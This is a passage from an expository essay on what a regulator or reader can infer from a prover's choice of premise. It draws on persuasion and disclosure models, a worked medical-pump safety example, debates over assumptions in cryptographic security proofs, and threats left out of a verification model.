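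Hedlund proves that in every remaining equilibrium, either the two types choose different tests, so that the choice reveals the private information, or the test reveals the state completely. This is because confident senders have less to fear from an accurate test. A firm that is 80% sure its pump is good expects to pass a perfect test 80% of the time, while a firm that is 40% sure expects to pass 40% of the time. If both used the same imperfect test, there would be a more accurate test that the confident firm would prefer and the other firm would not, even if choosing it convinced the regulator that the firm was confident. The confident firm would switch to that test, so sharing an imperfect test cannot be an equilibrium.

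The confident firm usually has to run a more revealing test than it would if the regulator already knew its type, because otherwise the less confident firm would copy it. The regulator can therefore be better off not knowing the firm's type. Hedlund suggests that a drug company would be keen to show the FDA its earlier research before choosing a trial protocol, and that the FDA might be less keen to see it. In the model, only the less confident firm ever runs an uninformative test, which therefore reveals its type. However, a confident firm whose test goes badly can end up with a worse reputation than a firm that ran an uninformative one.

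### When types can pool

Koessler and Skreta reach a different conclusion because they give the sender more power. Their sender knows the true state and can choose any rule for turning it into a report, including one that reports the state itself. Senders of different types can then use the same rule without loss, because its reports can convey anything that the choice between rules would have revealed. The receiver may therefore learn nothing from the choice, even if the report reveals a great deal. Economists call this the inscrutability principle and credit it to Roger Myerson.

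Private information can still change which rules are stable. Koessler and Skreta rework the courtroom example with a prosecutor who knows whether the defendant is guilty and wants the longest sentence he can get. The judge imposes twenty years if the probability of guilt is at least 1/3, and the initial probability is 1/6. The best plan for an uninformed prosecutor is to convict every guilty defendant and 40% of innocent ones. In this example, though, the plan remains stable when the prosecutor is informed, because a prosecutor with a guilty defendant already gets the most he can.

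If the judge also imposes thirty years when the probability of guilt reaches 2/3, an uninformed prosecutor would still choose the old plan. But a prosecutor who knows that the defendant is guilty could get thirty years by revealing everything, so he won't settle for twenty. Among the plans he would accept, the best for prosecutors on average gives every guilty defendant thirty years and convicts only 10% of innocent ones, so innocent defendants are safer when the prosecutor has private knowledge.

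Koessler and Skreta call a plan interim optimal if no type, or group of types, would gain from switching to another plan when the receiver attributes the switch only to types that gain from it. They prove that every game of this kind has at least one such plan and that every such plan is an equilibrium. They also show that it makes no difference that the sender is informed if the receiver simply approves or refuses and the sender cares only about approval, which is close to the pump firm's situation. The same is true if an uninformed sender would have chosen to reveal everything.

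These results depend on how the receiver interprets an unexpected choice. In the courtroom example, if the judge may treat any unexpected investigation as a sign of innocence, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, including one in which the prosecutor never gets a conviction. Koessler and Skreta regard such equilibria as unreasonable, and Hedlund's criterion rules out similar ones in his model. But when a firm does something unusual, a regulator can't use a theorem to determine which interpretation the firm had in mind.

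### Whether private information helps the sender

Alonso and Câmara (2017), in *On the Value of Persuasion by Experts*, ask whether a sender would want private information before choosing a test. In their example, a defendant has money in country A or country B, and the money is equally likely to be legal or the proceeds of corruption. The judge convicts only if she is certain of guilt, and the prosecutor can investigate the banks of only one country. A prosecutor who does not know where the money is picks the right country half the time and gets a conviction in 25% of cases. One who has privately learned the country gets every guilty defendant convicted, which is 50% of cases. The judge can infer from his choice of country where the account is, but not whether the money is legal.

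Alonso and Câmara prove that private information can never help a sender, whatever the two parties want, if and only if it is "sequentially redundant". This means that for any rule the sender might use to pick a test based on its private information, some available test is at least as informative as that information and the chosen test combined. The bank example fails this condition because no single investigation covers both countries. The condition always holds if the sender has access to a test that fully reveals the state. In that case expertise can even do harm, and they describe a retailer that benefits from hiring less knowledgeable salespeople.

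### When tests are costly

In *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (Jiang 2024), a sender pays for tests and a receiver then accepts or rejects. The cost comes from drawing pieces of evidence one at a time until the sender decides to stop, and good and bad news may cost different amounts. In a clinical trial, bad news costs more because the company has to give existing drugs to patients who do not recover. In a start-up, good news costs more if engineers get a bonus for each feature that works.

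If good news is not much more expensive than bad news, only one equilibrium meets a requirement somewhat stricter than Hedlund's. In that equilibrium, firms of different types choose different tests, except that the least confident may all decide not to test. Confident firms run more informative tests than they would if the receiver knew their type, so the receiver learns more. If good news is much more expensive, accurate tests are especially costly for confident firms because they expect more good news, so they no longer have a stronger reason than other firms to choose accuracy. Different types may then choose the same test, and in some equilibria the receiver learns less than it would from a firm with no private information.

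A receiver can learn more without being better off. If it accepts as soon as the evidence reaches its threshold, it gets evidence that only just reaches it, like the judge who convicts when the probability of guilt is exactly one half. Jiang finds that the receiver's payoff changes only if the receiver can commit to a stricter threshold than it would otherwise use. The legal standard of evidence for approving a drug might be such a commitment.

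Jiang also points out that the predictions are sensitive to the cost of tests. If tests are free and the receiver only accepts or rejects, all the equilibria that pass the requirement are pooling, so the choice of test reveals nothing. If tests have even a tiny cost, and good news is not disproportionately expensive, the types separate. In Hedlund's model, the types separate without any costs, but the receiver responds to every small change in belief. A verifier would need to know a lot about its own decision rule and the prover's costs before relying on either prediction.

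### From experiments to finished proofs

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a prosecutor chooses an investigation and then waits for a result that may go against him. The firms in Hedlund's and Jiang's models do the same. The pump firm, by contrast, usually has its proof before it approaches the regulator, so it already knows that the proof checker will accept the proof and takes no risk by having it checked.

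Suppose instead that the firm had to announce its premise before it knew whether a proof existed. Announcing a premise would then be like choosing an investigation, and finding a proof would be like getting the report "guilty". A strong premise would correspond to a lenient investigation, because an unsafe pump can have a valid proof from A2 if its sensor's error exceeds 1%. Suppose 30 of every 100 pumps are safe, and A2 yields proofs for all 30 and for 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A pump with a proof would then have an even chance of being safe, as in the courtroom example, and the other 40 firms would have nothing to submit.

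A firm that chooses its premise after finding the proof is never among those 40, so the prosecutor's 60% can't be used to estimate how often such a firm will succeed. The variant in which the prosecutor may hide his results is closer to the firm's situation, since a firm can also keep quiet about a failed proof. But it assumes the regulator knows which premise the firm set out to use. If the firm can try other premises in secret, it is running extra experiments, and the regulator faces a different problem. The conclusion that the choice reveals nothing also fails, because it depended on the prosecutor's ignorance, whereas the pump firm knows what its engineers tried and what its bench tests showed.

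Kamenica and Gentzkow's upper bound still holds. They prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger average gain than committing to a test in advance. Suppose a regulator approves a pump only when P(S|c) is at least 0.95, and its probabilities match how firms behave. Then at least 95% of the pumps it approves are safe. If 60% of all pumps are safe, it will approve at most 0.60/0.95 of them, or about 63%, whatever premises firms choose. This limit isn't guaranteed if the regulator is wrong about how firms behave.

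The disclosure models apply best here because they concern evidence the sender already has. A proof is verifiable, and a firm can't submit a valid proof it doesn't have. It can, however, show less than it has, because a proof of S from A1 also gives a proof from A2. If every firm knew whether it could prove S from A1, and gained from showing the stronger result, unraveling would lead every firm that could prove it to do so. The regulator would then conclude that any firm offering A2 had no proof from A1. Each exception to unraveling also has a counterpart here. The firm may never have attempted the harder proof, as in Dye's model. The attempt may have been too expensive, or A2 may already be enough for approval. Even full unraveling would reveal only how much sensor error the software can tolerate, not how large the error is.

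Hedlund's argument does not apply to the finished proof, because confident and doubtful firms are equally sure that it will pass the checker. The argument can apply to the premise if an inspector will measure the sensor later, since firms that privately doubt their sensors would then tend to avoid A2. Without a later test, the argument gives no reason to infer confidence from a firm's choice of A2.

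Koessler and Skreta's theorems require a sender that can reveal the true state. The pump firm cannot, since even its best proof leaves some premise uncertain. Their side-effect example requires only that firms that know of a problem choose differently from firms that do not, which can be as true of premises as of trial designs. Alonso and Câmara's case in which expertise never helps the sender also does not apply if no proof or test settles whether the pump is safe. The firm may be more like the prosecutor who knows which country's banks to search, in that knowing which premise will yield a proof is valuable in itself.

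Jiang's distinction between the costs of good and bad news applies to a test that is still running, but a firm has already paid for its proof by the time it submits it. Cost can still separate firms in a way that Kamenica and Gentzkow trace to Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, where a high level of education costs less for people of high ability. If a firm's software tolerates a 10% sensor error, a proof from A1 may take only a little more work than a proof from A2, but if it doesn't, no amount of work will produce a valid proof from A1.

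## Inferring failed weaker attempts from a strong premise

A regulator that receives a proof of S from A2 may suspect that the firm first tried to prove S from A1 and failed. If the suspicion is right, the pump might exceed the dose limit when its sensor is off by 5%, and the regulator should be less confident in S than before it considered the firm's choice of A2.

The full argument has six steps:

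1. A proof from a weaker premise gives a better guarantee.
2. The firm gains from offering the best guarantee it can.
3. If the firm had a proof from A1, it would therefore have offered it.
4. The firm offered A2, so it has no proof from A1.
5. The firm would have looked for such a proof, so it tried and failed.
6. Its engineers would have found a proof if there were one, so none exists.

Only step 1 is a matter of logic, because the other steps depend on how firms behave. Steps 2 to 4 apply the unraveling argument to proofs and have the same exceptions. Step 5 infers what the firm did from what it has, and step 6 then infers what the pump is like. A regulator can consistently accept step 4 without accepting steps 5 and 6.

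### "Some" and "not all"

People make a similar inference in ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to follow a rule he called the maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the conversation requires. If a teacher says that some of her students passed, her listeners conclude that not all of them did. "Some passed" would still be true if everyone had passed, but the listeners assume she would then have said "all". The theorem "if A2, then S" corresponds to "some", because its stronger premise makes it less informative.

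The teacher did not state the conclusion, so she can add "in fact, they all did" without contradicting herself. Likewise, a firm that has submitted a proof from A2 can later produce one from A1 without contradicting itself.

Linguists also distinguish two conclusions a listener might draw. The cautious one is that the teacher doesn't know that all her students passed. To conclude that some failed, the listener must also assume that she knows everyone's result, and linguists call this added assumption the epistemic step. The assumption would be wrong if she had marked only half the papers. Step 6 of the argument about the pump needs the same kind of assumption, but a firm that has spent two weeks looking for a proof is more like the teacher who has marked only half the papers.

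Grice's speaker is also cooperative, while the firm wants approval. Self-interest can have the same effect as cooperation if a better guarantee makes approval more likely, but only until the regulator is satisfied. A driver with £50 in her purse can say yes when asked whether she has £5 for the car park, and nobody infers that she has less than £10. Similarly, if the regulator's rules ask for a proof from A2, a firm that supplies one has met the requirement, and the regulator can't infer from this that the firm tried a weaker premise and failed.

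### Other reasons to offer the stronger premise

The firm may never have tried A1. Its engineers may have obtained a proof from A2 on their first attempt and moved on to the next task, in which case their choice of A2 is evidence about their habits but not about the software.

The weaker proof may also have been too much work, but that is hard to separate from failure. Suppose the engineers look at the software, see that it would need rewriting to tolerate a 10% error, and don't begin. They would say the weaker proof was too much work, but the reason is that no such proof exists for the pump as built.

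Convention can also favour the stronger premise. If every earlier applicant assumed 1%, a firm that assumes 10% may face awkward questions about why it expects its sensors to be so bad.

Finally, the firm may be confident that A2 is true. If it has measured a thousand sensors and found none with an error above 0.4%, it doesn't need a proof that covers a 10% error. If this is why the firm chose A2, the choice is evidence that the sensor is accurate. A failed attempt at A1 would instead be evidence against the software.

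### The pump in numbers

Suppose the regulator is less sure of the sensor than in the earlier examples and gives A2 a probability of 0.70 and A1 0.98. It assumes that every firm can prove S from A2 and that a proof from A1 exists for 60% of pumps. If one exists, a diligent firm has a 0.8 probability of looking for it and, if it looks, a 0.9 probability of finding it. A firm that finds a proof from A1 always shows it.

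Out of 1,000 diligent firms, 600 have a pump for which a proof from A1 exists, and 432 of them find it and show it. The remaining 168 offer A2, as do the 400 firms for which no proof from A1 exists. The probability that a proof from A1 exists, given that the firm offered A2, is therefore 168/568, or about 0.30. If firms try with a probability of only 0.2, 108 of them show a proof from A1, and the probability given A2 is 492/892, or about 0.55. In general, if a proof exists with probability e, a firm tries with probability t and an attempt succeeds with probability s,

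P(proof from A1 exists | A2 offered) = e(1 − ts) / (1 − ets).

If t is zero, this equals e and the regulator learns nothing from the choice. If t and s are both 1, this equals zero and the regulator can accept all six steps.

To get from here to P(S), the regulator needs to know how the pump behaves with a worse sensor. Suppose the pump always exceeds the limit if the error is above 10%. Where a proof from A1 exists, the pump is then safe exactly when A1 is true, so P(S) is 0.98. Where none exists, suppose the pump is safe in 30% of the cases in which the error is above 1%. P(S) is then 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.3, or 0.79. Before the regulator sees the firm's choice,

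P(S) = 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.79 = 0.904.

After a diligent firm offers A2, P(S) falls to 0.846. If firms try with a probability of only 0.2, P(S) falls to 0.895. Even a regulator certain that no proof from A1 existed would give S a probability of 0.79, because A2 may be true, in which case the proof establishes S.

These figures rest on three independence assumptions:

- Whether a proof from A1 exists is independent of the sensor's error. This would be false if careful firms both bought better sensors and wrote more tolerant software.
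- The firm's effort and success are independent of the sensor's error, so P(A2) stays at 0.70 after the choice.
- Once the regulator knows whether a proof from A1 exists, the firm's effort tells it nothing more about the pump.

With one further assumption, that firms try equally often whether or not a proof exists, the regulator can also estimate what happened before a firm offered A2:

| What happened before the firm offered A2 | Firms that try with probability 0.8 | Firms that try with probability 0.2 |
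|---|---|---|
| Tried A1, and no proof exists | 56% | 9% |
| Tried A1, and missed a proof that exists | 8% | 1% |
| Never tried A1, and no proof exists | 14% | 36% |
| Never tried A1, though a proof exists | 21% | 54% |

A regulator who suspects a failed attempt is right about 65% of the time for diligent firms and about 10% of the time for the others. If the regulator learned that a firm had tried and failed, P(S) would be about 0.81. If it learned that the firm had never tried, P(S) would return to 0.904, because there was no attempt that could have revealed anything.

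### When the choice shows confidence

The second independence assumption rules out the possibility that firms try for A1 less often when they trust their sensors. Suppose instead that firms know whether their sensors stay within 1%. Those with good sensors try for A1 with probability 0.2, and those with worse sensors try with probability 0.8. Seeing A2 now raises the probability that A2 is true from 0.70 to about 0.79, but P(S) still falls slightly, from 0.904 to 0.890.

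This happens because the regulator's conclusions after the two possible submissions must average out to 0.904, so A2 can raise P(S) only if A1 would lower it. Even if only firms with sensors worse than 1% tried for a proof from A1, a pump with such a proof would be safe with probability 0.28/0.30, or about 0.93. That is above 0.904, so in this example A2 must lower P(S), however good the news about the sensor is.

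The confident reading can still be the better one if some firms don't apply. Suppose all firms try for A1 with probability 0.8 again, but an inspector will measure the sensor of any firm that offers A2. This deters half of the firms that would have offered A2 with a sensor worse than 1%. The probability that A2 is true, given that a firm offers it, rises to about 0.82, and P(S) rises to about 0.91. A strong premise is therefore a more convincing sign of confidence if the prover would suffer were it false.

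### A proof nobody found and a proof that does not exist

A regulator might learn that the firm's engineers looked for a proof from A1 without success, that someone showed no such proof exists, or that the firm has a counterexample, such as a simulated treatment in which the sensor reads 6% low and the patient gets too much of the drug. An unsuccessful search is weak evidence about the pump, while the counterexample shows at least one way it can fail. The firm's choice of A2 would look the same in all three cases.

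Cryptographers have long argued about these differences because most of their security proofs are conditional. A typical proof, called a security reduction, shows how to turn any efficient attack on a scheme into an efficient method of solving some mathematical problem, such as factoring a large number. Nobody can prove the problem is hard, so the proof takes its hardness as a premise.

Damgård, in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, describes an attacker who records all the encrypted messages on a network and then breaks into some of the computers one at a time, choosing each target based on what he has already read. It seems obvious that he learns only the messages sent to the computers he breaks into, but the natural proof of this fails. It uses a simulator that must show the attacker a convincing imitation of the network while knowing only those messages. The simulator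 has to produce the encrypted messages before it knows their contents, so when the attacker later breaks into a computer and decrypts one, he finds the wrong text.

Damgård says this shows only that one proof technique fails. There may be another proof, or there may be an attack, and he would consider it naive to rule out an attack just because nobody can think of one. Cryptographers can get a proof by changing the system. "Non-committing" encryption lets the simulator decide later what a message appears to contain, but the known versions need fresh key material for every message and an exchange between sender and receiver. In practice, people use ordinary encryption because it is more efficient. Damgård has no objection as long as they understand the risk.

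In this real case, someone tried the more demanding proof, failed, and still couldn't tell whether the system was unsafe. A regulator in the same position should lower its confidence more the better the attempt was. In the pump example, where attempts find an existing proof 90% of the time, a failed attempt leaves a 13% chance that a proof exists. If attempts succeeded only half the time, that chance would be 43%.

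When cryptographers do show that no proof exists, they usually rule out only one kind of proof. A function is one-way if it is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and a hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Researchers have long tried to build collision-resistant hash functions from one-way functions. Holmgren and Lombardi cite "black-box separations", results going back to 1998 that rule out constructions which use the one-way function without exploiting how it works inside. They therefore build the hash functions from a stronger premise, that no efficient algorithm can reverse the function on two independent challenges with more than a tiny probability. Readers don't need to infer a failed attempt at the weaker premise, because Holmgren and Lombardi explain the obstacle in their abstract.

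### Random oracles

The best-known strong premise in cryptography is that a real hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string, behaves like a random oracle. The oracle is an imaginary device to which every party can send inputs. It returns a random string for each new input and repeats its answer if anyone sends the same input again. Cryptographers prove a scheme secure in this random oracle model, then replace the oracle with a real hash function. No real hash function strictly satisfies the premise because, as Damgård notes, specifying the function fixes all its outputs.

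In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi proved that some encryption and signature schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real function in its place. These schemes are counterexamples to the general rule that a proof with a random oracle guarantees a secure real scheme. Damgård explains that researchers engineered them to detect whether they are running with a random oracle or a real function, and to do something insecure if the function is real. Nobody trying to build a secure scheme would include such a check, so the counterexamples prove that the premise can fail but give little evidence about whether it fails for a scheme designed to be secure.

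Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *The Random Oracle Model*, argue that needing a random oracle in a proof is no evidence of a real weakness in the scheme. They infer this partly from failed attempts to find natural schemes for which the model fails. In a later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, they say that despite researchers' best efforts, the model has failed only for contrived schemes that violate obvious cryptographic principles. If natural examples existed, someone would presumably have found one by now.

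Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, had already objected to this kind of reasoning in reply to an earlier article by the pair. He argued that a contrived counterexample doesn't show that anyone looked for a natural one and failed, because researchers may have had other reasons not to look, and he offered himself as an example. He also warned that a problem that is contrived in one setting can be natural in another. Attacks that rely on getting chosen messages decrypted, for example, once seemed contrived but later affected real systems.

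Both sides need to estimate how hard people tried. Koblitz and Menezes have the stronger argument to the extent that cryptographers study random-oracle schemes closely. They report that by the end of 2018 Google Scholar listed 300 articles with "without random oracles" in the title. However, these articles mostly try to avoid the premise rather than test it. They are better evidence of whether a designer who relies on a random oracle has failed to find a proof without one.

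Often a proof without the strong premise exists, but for a different scheme. Koblitz and Menezes describe a variant of the RSA signature scheme designed to avoid random oracles. Suppose Bob wins an online lottery in which players sign their numbers. In the variant, an attacker can easily construct his own key under which Bob's signature on the winning number also appears valid, and can then claim the prize. RSA signatures with a fixed exponent resist this attack. The standard definition of a secure signature doesn't cover it, so the proof for the variant is correct even though removing the strong premise made the scheme worse in this respect.

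This is a problem for the second step of the argument about the pump. The firm might be able to prove S from A1 if it rewrote the software to stop much earlier, but the new pump might cut some treatments short. In that case, choosing A2 reflects a decision about the product. The regulator should ask whether the firm could have proved S from the weaker premise, A1, for this pump, since a redesigned pump is a different option with its own drawbacks.

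In *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, written for a panel in 2013, Goldreich allows for such decisions outside theoretical research. He says that people who need a working scheme must weigh the cost-effectiveness of riskier assumptions, and sometimes legal liability. He accepts that the random oracle model may offer the best assurance currently possible for a particular design. For theory, he regards it only as a sanity check, because failing with a random oracle shows that a design is bad, but passing doesn't show that it is good.

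### Assumptions made to fit one scheme

A designer who cannot prove a scheme secure from a familiar premise can write a new premise that makes the proof work. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, Naor imagines a cryptographer called Alice who has designed a signature scheme using a new function and a new hash. She bases its security on the assumption that nobody can forge a new signature even after seeing many genuine ones. Her colleague Bob wonders whether this is any weaker than assuming that the scheme is secure. If the premise is equivalent to S, the bound P(S) ≥ P(A) is true but useless, because the verifier needs to know P(S) to find P(A).

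In their position paper *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) describe a sharp increase in new assumptions that are complex to define and sometimes hard to separate from the schemes that use them. They propose that cryptographers rely on assumptions that are independent of the construction. An assumption that existed before the scheme can't have been written to make its proof work, although the designer may still have picked it from many others.

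Koblitz and Menezes had complained in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography* (2010) of a "menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems" in security proofs. Their later survey lists eleven cases in which researchers examined such problems, and most turned out to be easier than their proponents had believed:

- The authors of one encryption scheme claimed at least 80 bits of security, which means that an attack should take about 2^80 operations. Albrecht and colleagues recovered the private key in 5 minutes for one proposed set of parameters and 30 minutes for another.
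- After the first construction of an approximate "multilinear map" in 2013, cryptographers proposed four variants of a new assumption about such maps. Others showed that all four were false, and the attacks spread to several schemes for hiding how a program works.
- Boneh, Kogan and Woo introduced a variant of an existing problem in 2020, and other researchers solved it efficiently in 2021.
- Schnorr pointed out in 2001 that his blind signature scheme depended on the hardness of a problem called ROS. It took until 2021 for someone to publish a fast solution for large instances, which breaks the scheme when a signer runs many sessions at once.

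These cases show that a tailored premise can fail quickly, or after twenty years. They don't show how often tailored premises fail, because Koblitz and Menezes collected failures and didn't count the tailored assumptions that have survived. To set P(A) for a new assumption, a verifier would need both the number that failed and the number that survived.

An assumption's survival is also weak evidence if nobody has tried to break it, and Koblitz and Menezes explain why few people try. Suppose a scheme is secure if problem X is hard, but might still be secure if X is easy. A researcher who spends a year solving X has undermined the proof without breaking the scheme. The scheme's supporters can point out that it is still unbroken and offer a new proof based on a slightly different problem. So the prover's freedom to choose another premise gives other people less reason to test the current one.

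The same fact means that a false premise does not always make the conclusion false. In one of the eleven cases, involving an undeniable signature scheme, the solution to the assumed problem invalidated the security proof, while in another, attackers could recover the secret key within seconds. In terms of the pump, P(S|not-A) can be anywhere between 0 and 1. It tends to be near 0 if the premise does little more than restate S, because the conclusion then almost always fails when the premise does.

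#### The strong Diffie-Hellman assumptions

Relying on a logically stronger assumption can have a measurable downside. Many schemes rely on it being hard to find a secret exponent x from the value g^x in a suitable group. Under strong Diffie-Hellman assumptions, a related problem stays hard even if the attacker also receives g raised to the powers x², x³ and so on. The assumption gets stronger as the attacker receives more of these values.

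In 2006 the mathematician Jung Hee Cheon showed that the additional values can make x itself considerably easier to find in groups whose size has a suitable form. His result did not refute the assumptions, because x can still be infeasible to find in a large enough group. But a designer who had set the key size by the best attack on g^x alone could have ended up with less security than intended. The proofs rely on the additional values, so this loss comes directly from choosing a stronger premise.

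Boneh and Boyen used a strong Diffie-Hellman assumption to prove a signature scheme secure without random oracles. Koblitz and Menezes question whether this was progress. They say the evidence offered for the assumption's hardness came from the generic group model, in which an attacker can't exploit the group's structure. They consider the generic group premise arguably much stronger than the random oracle premise it was meant to replace, because real groups have structure to exploit, while a well-designed hash function has none that is visible.

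Calling a premise "stronger" in this comparison is a judgement about how much a reader must believe to accept it. A1 and A2 are easier to compare because A2 implies A1. Naor gives a similar example, in which the assumption that RSA is hard to break implies that factoring is hard. But with many pairs of cryptographic assumptions, neither implies the other, and then a designer's choice of one premise is no sign that she failed with a weaker one. She may have swapped one doubtful premise for another that her readers were less used to doubting.

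#### Replies to the critics

Critics of tailored assumptions can be right without discrediting conditional proofs in general. Goldreich answers that simple assumptions are easier to judge than others. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. He knows of no intuitive reason to expect such proofs to exist for hard problems, but they do exist if one-way functions do, and most people find it easy to believe that some processes are hard to reverse. The conditional proof therefore reduces a doubtful claim to a much more credible one.

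Bleichenbacher broke an older version of PKCS#1, a standard for RSA encryption, by exploiting error messages from the decryption software. The attack did not help anyone reverse RSA. Damgård points out that a proof reducing the security of the whole standard to the hardness of RSA would have ruled out such an attack, even if the proof had been too loose to help anyone choose a key size. Damgård also argues that a component that designers add only to make a proof work may stop an attack they never imagined.

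Neither reply defends a premise as complicated as the conclusion. Goldreich accepts that simplicity matters, and Damgård warns against proofs that amount to little more than "the system is secure under the assumption that it is secure".

### Premises that other people can refute

Naor answers Bob's question by classifying assumptions according to how easily someone could show them to be false. A cryptographer who believes that factoring is hard can publish a challenge, essentially a collection of large numbers to factor. If the assumption is false, somebody should be able to solve the challenge, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying. Naor calls such assumptions efficiently falsifiable. For RSA he knows only a larger challenge that takes more computation, and for some other assumptions the judge has to run the challenger's own program to see whether it works.

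The "knowledge of exponent" assumption does not fit any of his classes. It says, roughly, that anyone who can produce two given numbers, both raised to the same power, must know the exponent. To refute it, a critic would have to present a program that produces such pairs and then show that no other program could do the same and also output the exponent, and it isn't clear how anyone could show that.

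A strong premise is better evidence of a prover's confidence when it is efficiently falsifiable, because the prover risks embarrassment if it is false. A pump firm takes this risk if it assumes "Sensor error is at most 1%" and knows that an inspector will test the sensor on a bench. Choosing a premise that nobody can refute carries no such risk, so it is little evidence of what the prover believes. "Trained nurses will notice any unusual dose" is much harder to refute than the sensor claim, and a firm could adopt it without believing it. Even efficient falsifiability deters a prover from choosing a premise it doubts only if someone has a reason to attack that premise, and Koblitz and Menezes think such a reason is often missing.

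Cryptographers rarely know more than their readers about whether factoring is hard, so confidence based on private knowledge matters less for them than for the pump firm. The exception is someone who has secretly broken an assumption. Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, observes that a party which has broken one assumption, construction or system can reduce trust in any other. He concludes that provable security is still sound if people choose their assumptions carefully, and recommends transparent standardisation and "combiners", which join several schemes so that the result is secure if at least one of them is. The related worry that a designer might manipulate the constants in a standard is about selection from many candidates.

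### Theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians also publish theorems with strong premises, and readers hardly ever suspect them of hiding anything. Many results in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, or a generalised version of it. In 1976 Gary Miller gave a fast test for whether a number is prime that is guaranteed to work if a generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. In 1997 four mathematicians proved, on a similar assumption, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes.

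The first four steps of the argument about the pump work very well here. A proof without the hypothesis would have earned more credit, so readers can be almost certain that a mathematician who assumes the hypothesis has no such proof. They learn little from this, because they already knew that nobody could prove the hypothesis and that the known methods depended on it. Nor can they infer that the mathematician believes the hypothesis, since someone who doubted it would have written the same theorem.

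The last step, from "no proof found" to "no proof exists", fails in both examples. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a fast test for primes that needs no unproved hypothesis. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced an unconditional proof of the theorem on sums of three primes. A reader in 1980 would have been wrong to conclude from Miller's premise that a fast test without it was impossible, even though no one had found one yet.

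The custom of stating the premise openly helps. Goldreich says that in complexity theory it is unthinkable to rely on such a conjecture without saying so, and that researchers distinguish carefully between conjectures. He wants cryptographers to do the same, by writing "we can do this, assuming A" instead of "we can do this". The pump firm has met that standard by stating A2, but it has not disclosed why it chose 1%. The regulator therefore has to estimate how likely the firm was to try for 10%, whereas a number theorist's readers know which obstacle made her assume the premise.

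## What a left-out threat reveals

The regulator can question the pump firm's sensor premise because it appears in the proof. Suppose the pump also has a wireless interface that nurses use to change the programmed rate, but the firm models only the sensor, the software and the motor. The firm has then proved S for a pump without wireless access. The conclusion applies to the real pump only if wireless tampering never changes the dose, and that assumption doesn't appear in the proof.

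### An omission is a premise

The proof shows that everything the model of the pump allows respects the dose limit. This holds for the real pump only if the model allows at least everything the real pump can do. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation. If an intruder raises the rate from 10 to 100 mL/hour, the real pump does something the model doesn't allow, and the proof no longer applies.

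Tampering is a threat class, meaning a kind of event or attack that could make the system fail. The firm could have included it under any of these premises, which run from weakest to strongest:

- Intruders may send the pump any command they like.
- Intruders may send commands, but they can't forge the hospital's digital signature.
- No intruder's command ever reaches the software.

The firm has in effect chosen the last of these by leaving out wireless commands. A premise about sensor error usually allows for some error, such as 1% or 10%, while the omission assumes there is no tampering. An omission can therefore be the strongest premise in a proof, even though nobody wrote it down.

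A left-out threat can also make the regulator's lower bound on P(S) too high. If the regulator gives A1 a probability of 0.98 and "tampering never changes the dose" a probability of 0.90, a proof that relies on both premises guarantees only that P(S) is at least 0.88. A regulator that overlooked the second premise would set the bound at 0.98.

Some omissions are harmless. A pump with no wireless interface doesn't need a model of wireless attacks. A model can also cover a threat class without naming it. If the firm's model lets the programmed rate jump to any value at any moment, a proof of S covers every intruder who can only change the rate. The regulator therefore needs to check what the model allows the pump to do, not just whether it mentions tampering.

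### Declared, undeclared and unconsidered threats

A firm might write "this proof does not cover attacks through the wireless interface". It might instead leave such attacks out without comment, either after considering them or because nobody at the firm thought of them. The theorem is the same in all three cases, but the regulator can infer different things about the firm from each.

When a firm declares that it excluded a threat, the regulator learns that the firm considered the threat and can see what to test by other means. The firm may have excluded it because it ran out of money, or because it knows that the interface is weak. But a firm with a weak interface has a reason not to draw attention to it, so if the regulator might otherwise have missed the threat, a declaration is usually a better sign than silence. If the regulator would have noticed the threat anyway, the firm loses nothing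 by declaring the exclusion, so the regulator learns little from its candour.

A firm that knowingly leaves out a threat without saying so may know something about the interface that the regulator doesn't. A firm that never thought of tampering can't have been hiding a known weakness, but it probably never designed a defence either. The regulator usually can't tell concealment from oversight from the submission alone, so its estimate has to allow for both.

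### How the norm in the field fixes the meaning

Suppose 30% of pumps have a weak wireless interface. A firm with a weak interface never covers tampering in its proof, because no valid proof of S exists once the model includes intruders. A firm with a sound interface may or may not cover it. The regulator knows all this and receives a proof that leaves tampering out.

If 90% of firms with a sound interface cover tampering, then out of 100 firms, 63 cover it. The other 37 consist of 30 with a weak interface and 7 with a sound one, so the probability of a weak interface given the omission is 30/37, or about 0.81. In general, if a share w of all firms have a weak interface and a share r of all firms cover tampering,

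P(weak | tampering left out) = w / (1 − r).

The table also shows P(S), assuming further that a pump respects the limit with probability 0.95 if its interface is sound and 0.75 if it is weak.

| Firms with a sound interface that cover tampering | Probability of a weak interface, given the omission | P(S), given the omission |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.89 |

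The firm has submitted the same proof in every row. The right inference for the regulator to draw from the omission depends on what other firms do, as it did with the drug firm's narrow trial. The calculation doesn't require firms to know in advance whether their interface is weak, since a firm that tried to cover tampering in its proof and failed would also leave tampering out.

The regulator can find r by counting earlier submissions, but needs another source for w, such as tests in which security engineers attack a sample of pumps. If nobody in the field covers tampering, the regulator learns nothing new from the omission, but 30% of the pumps still have a weak interface.

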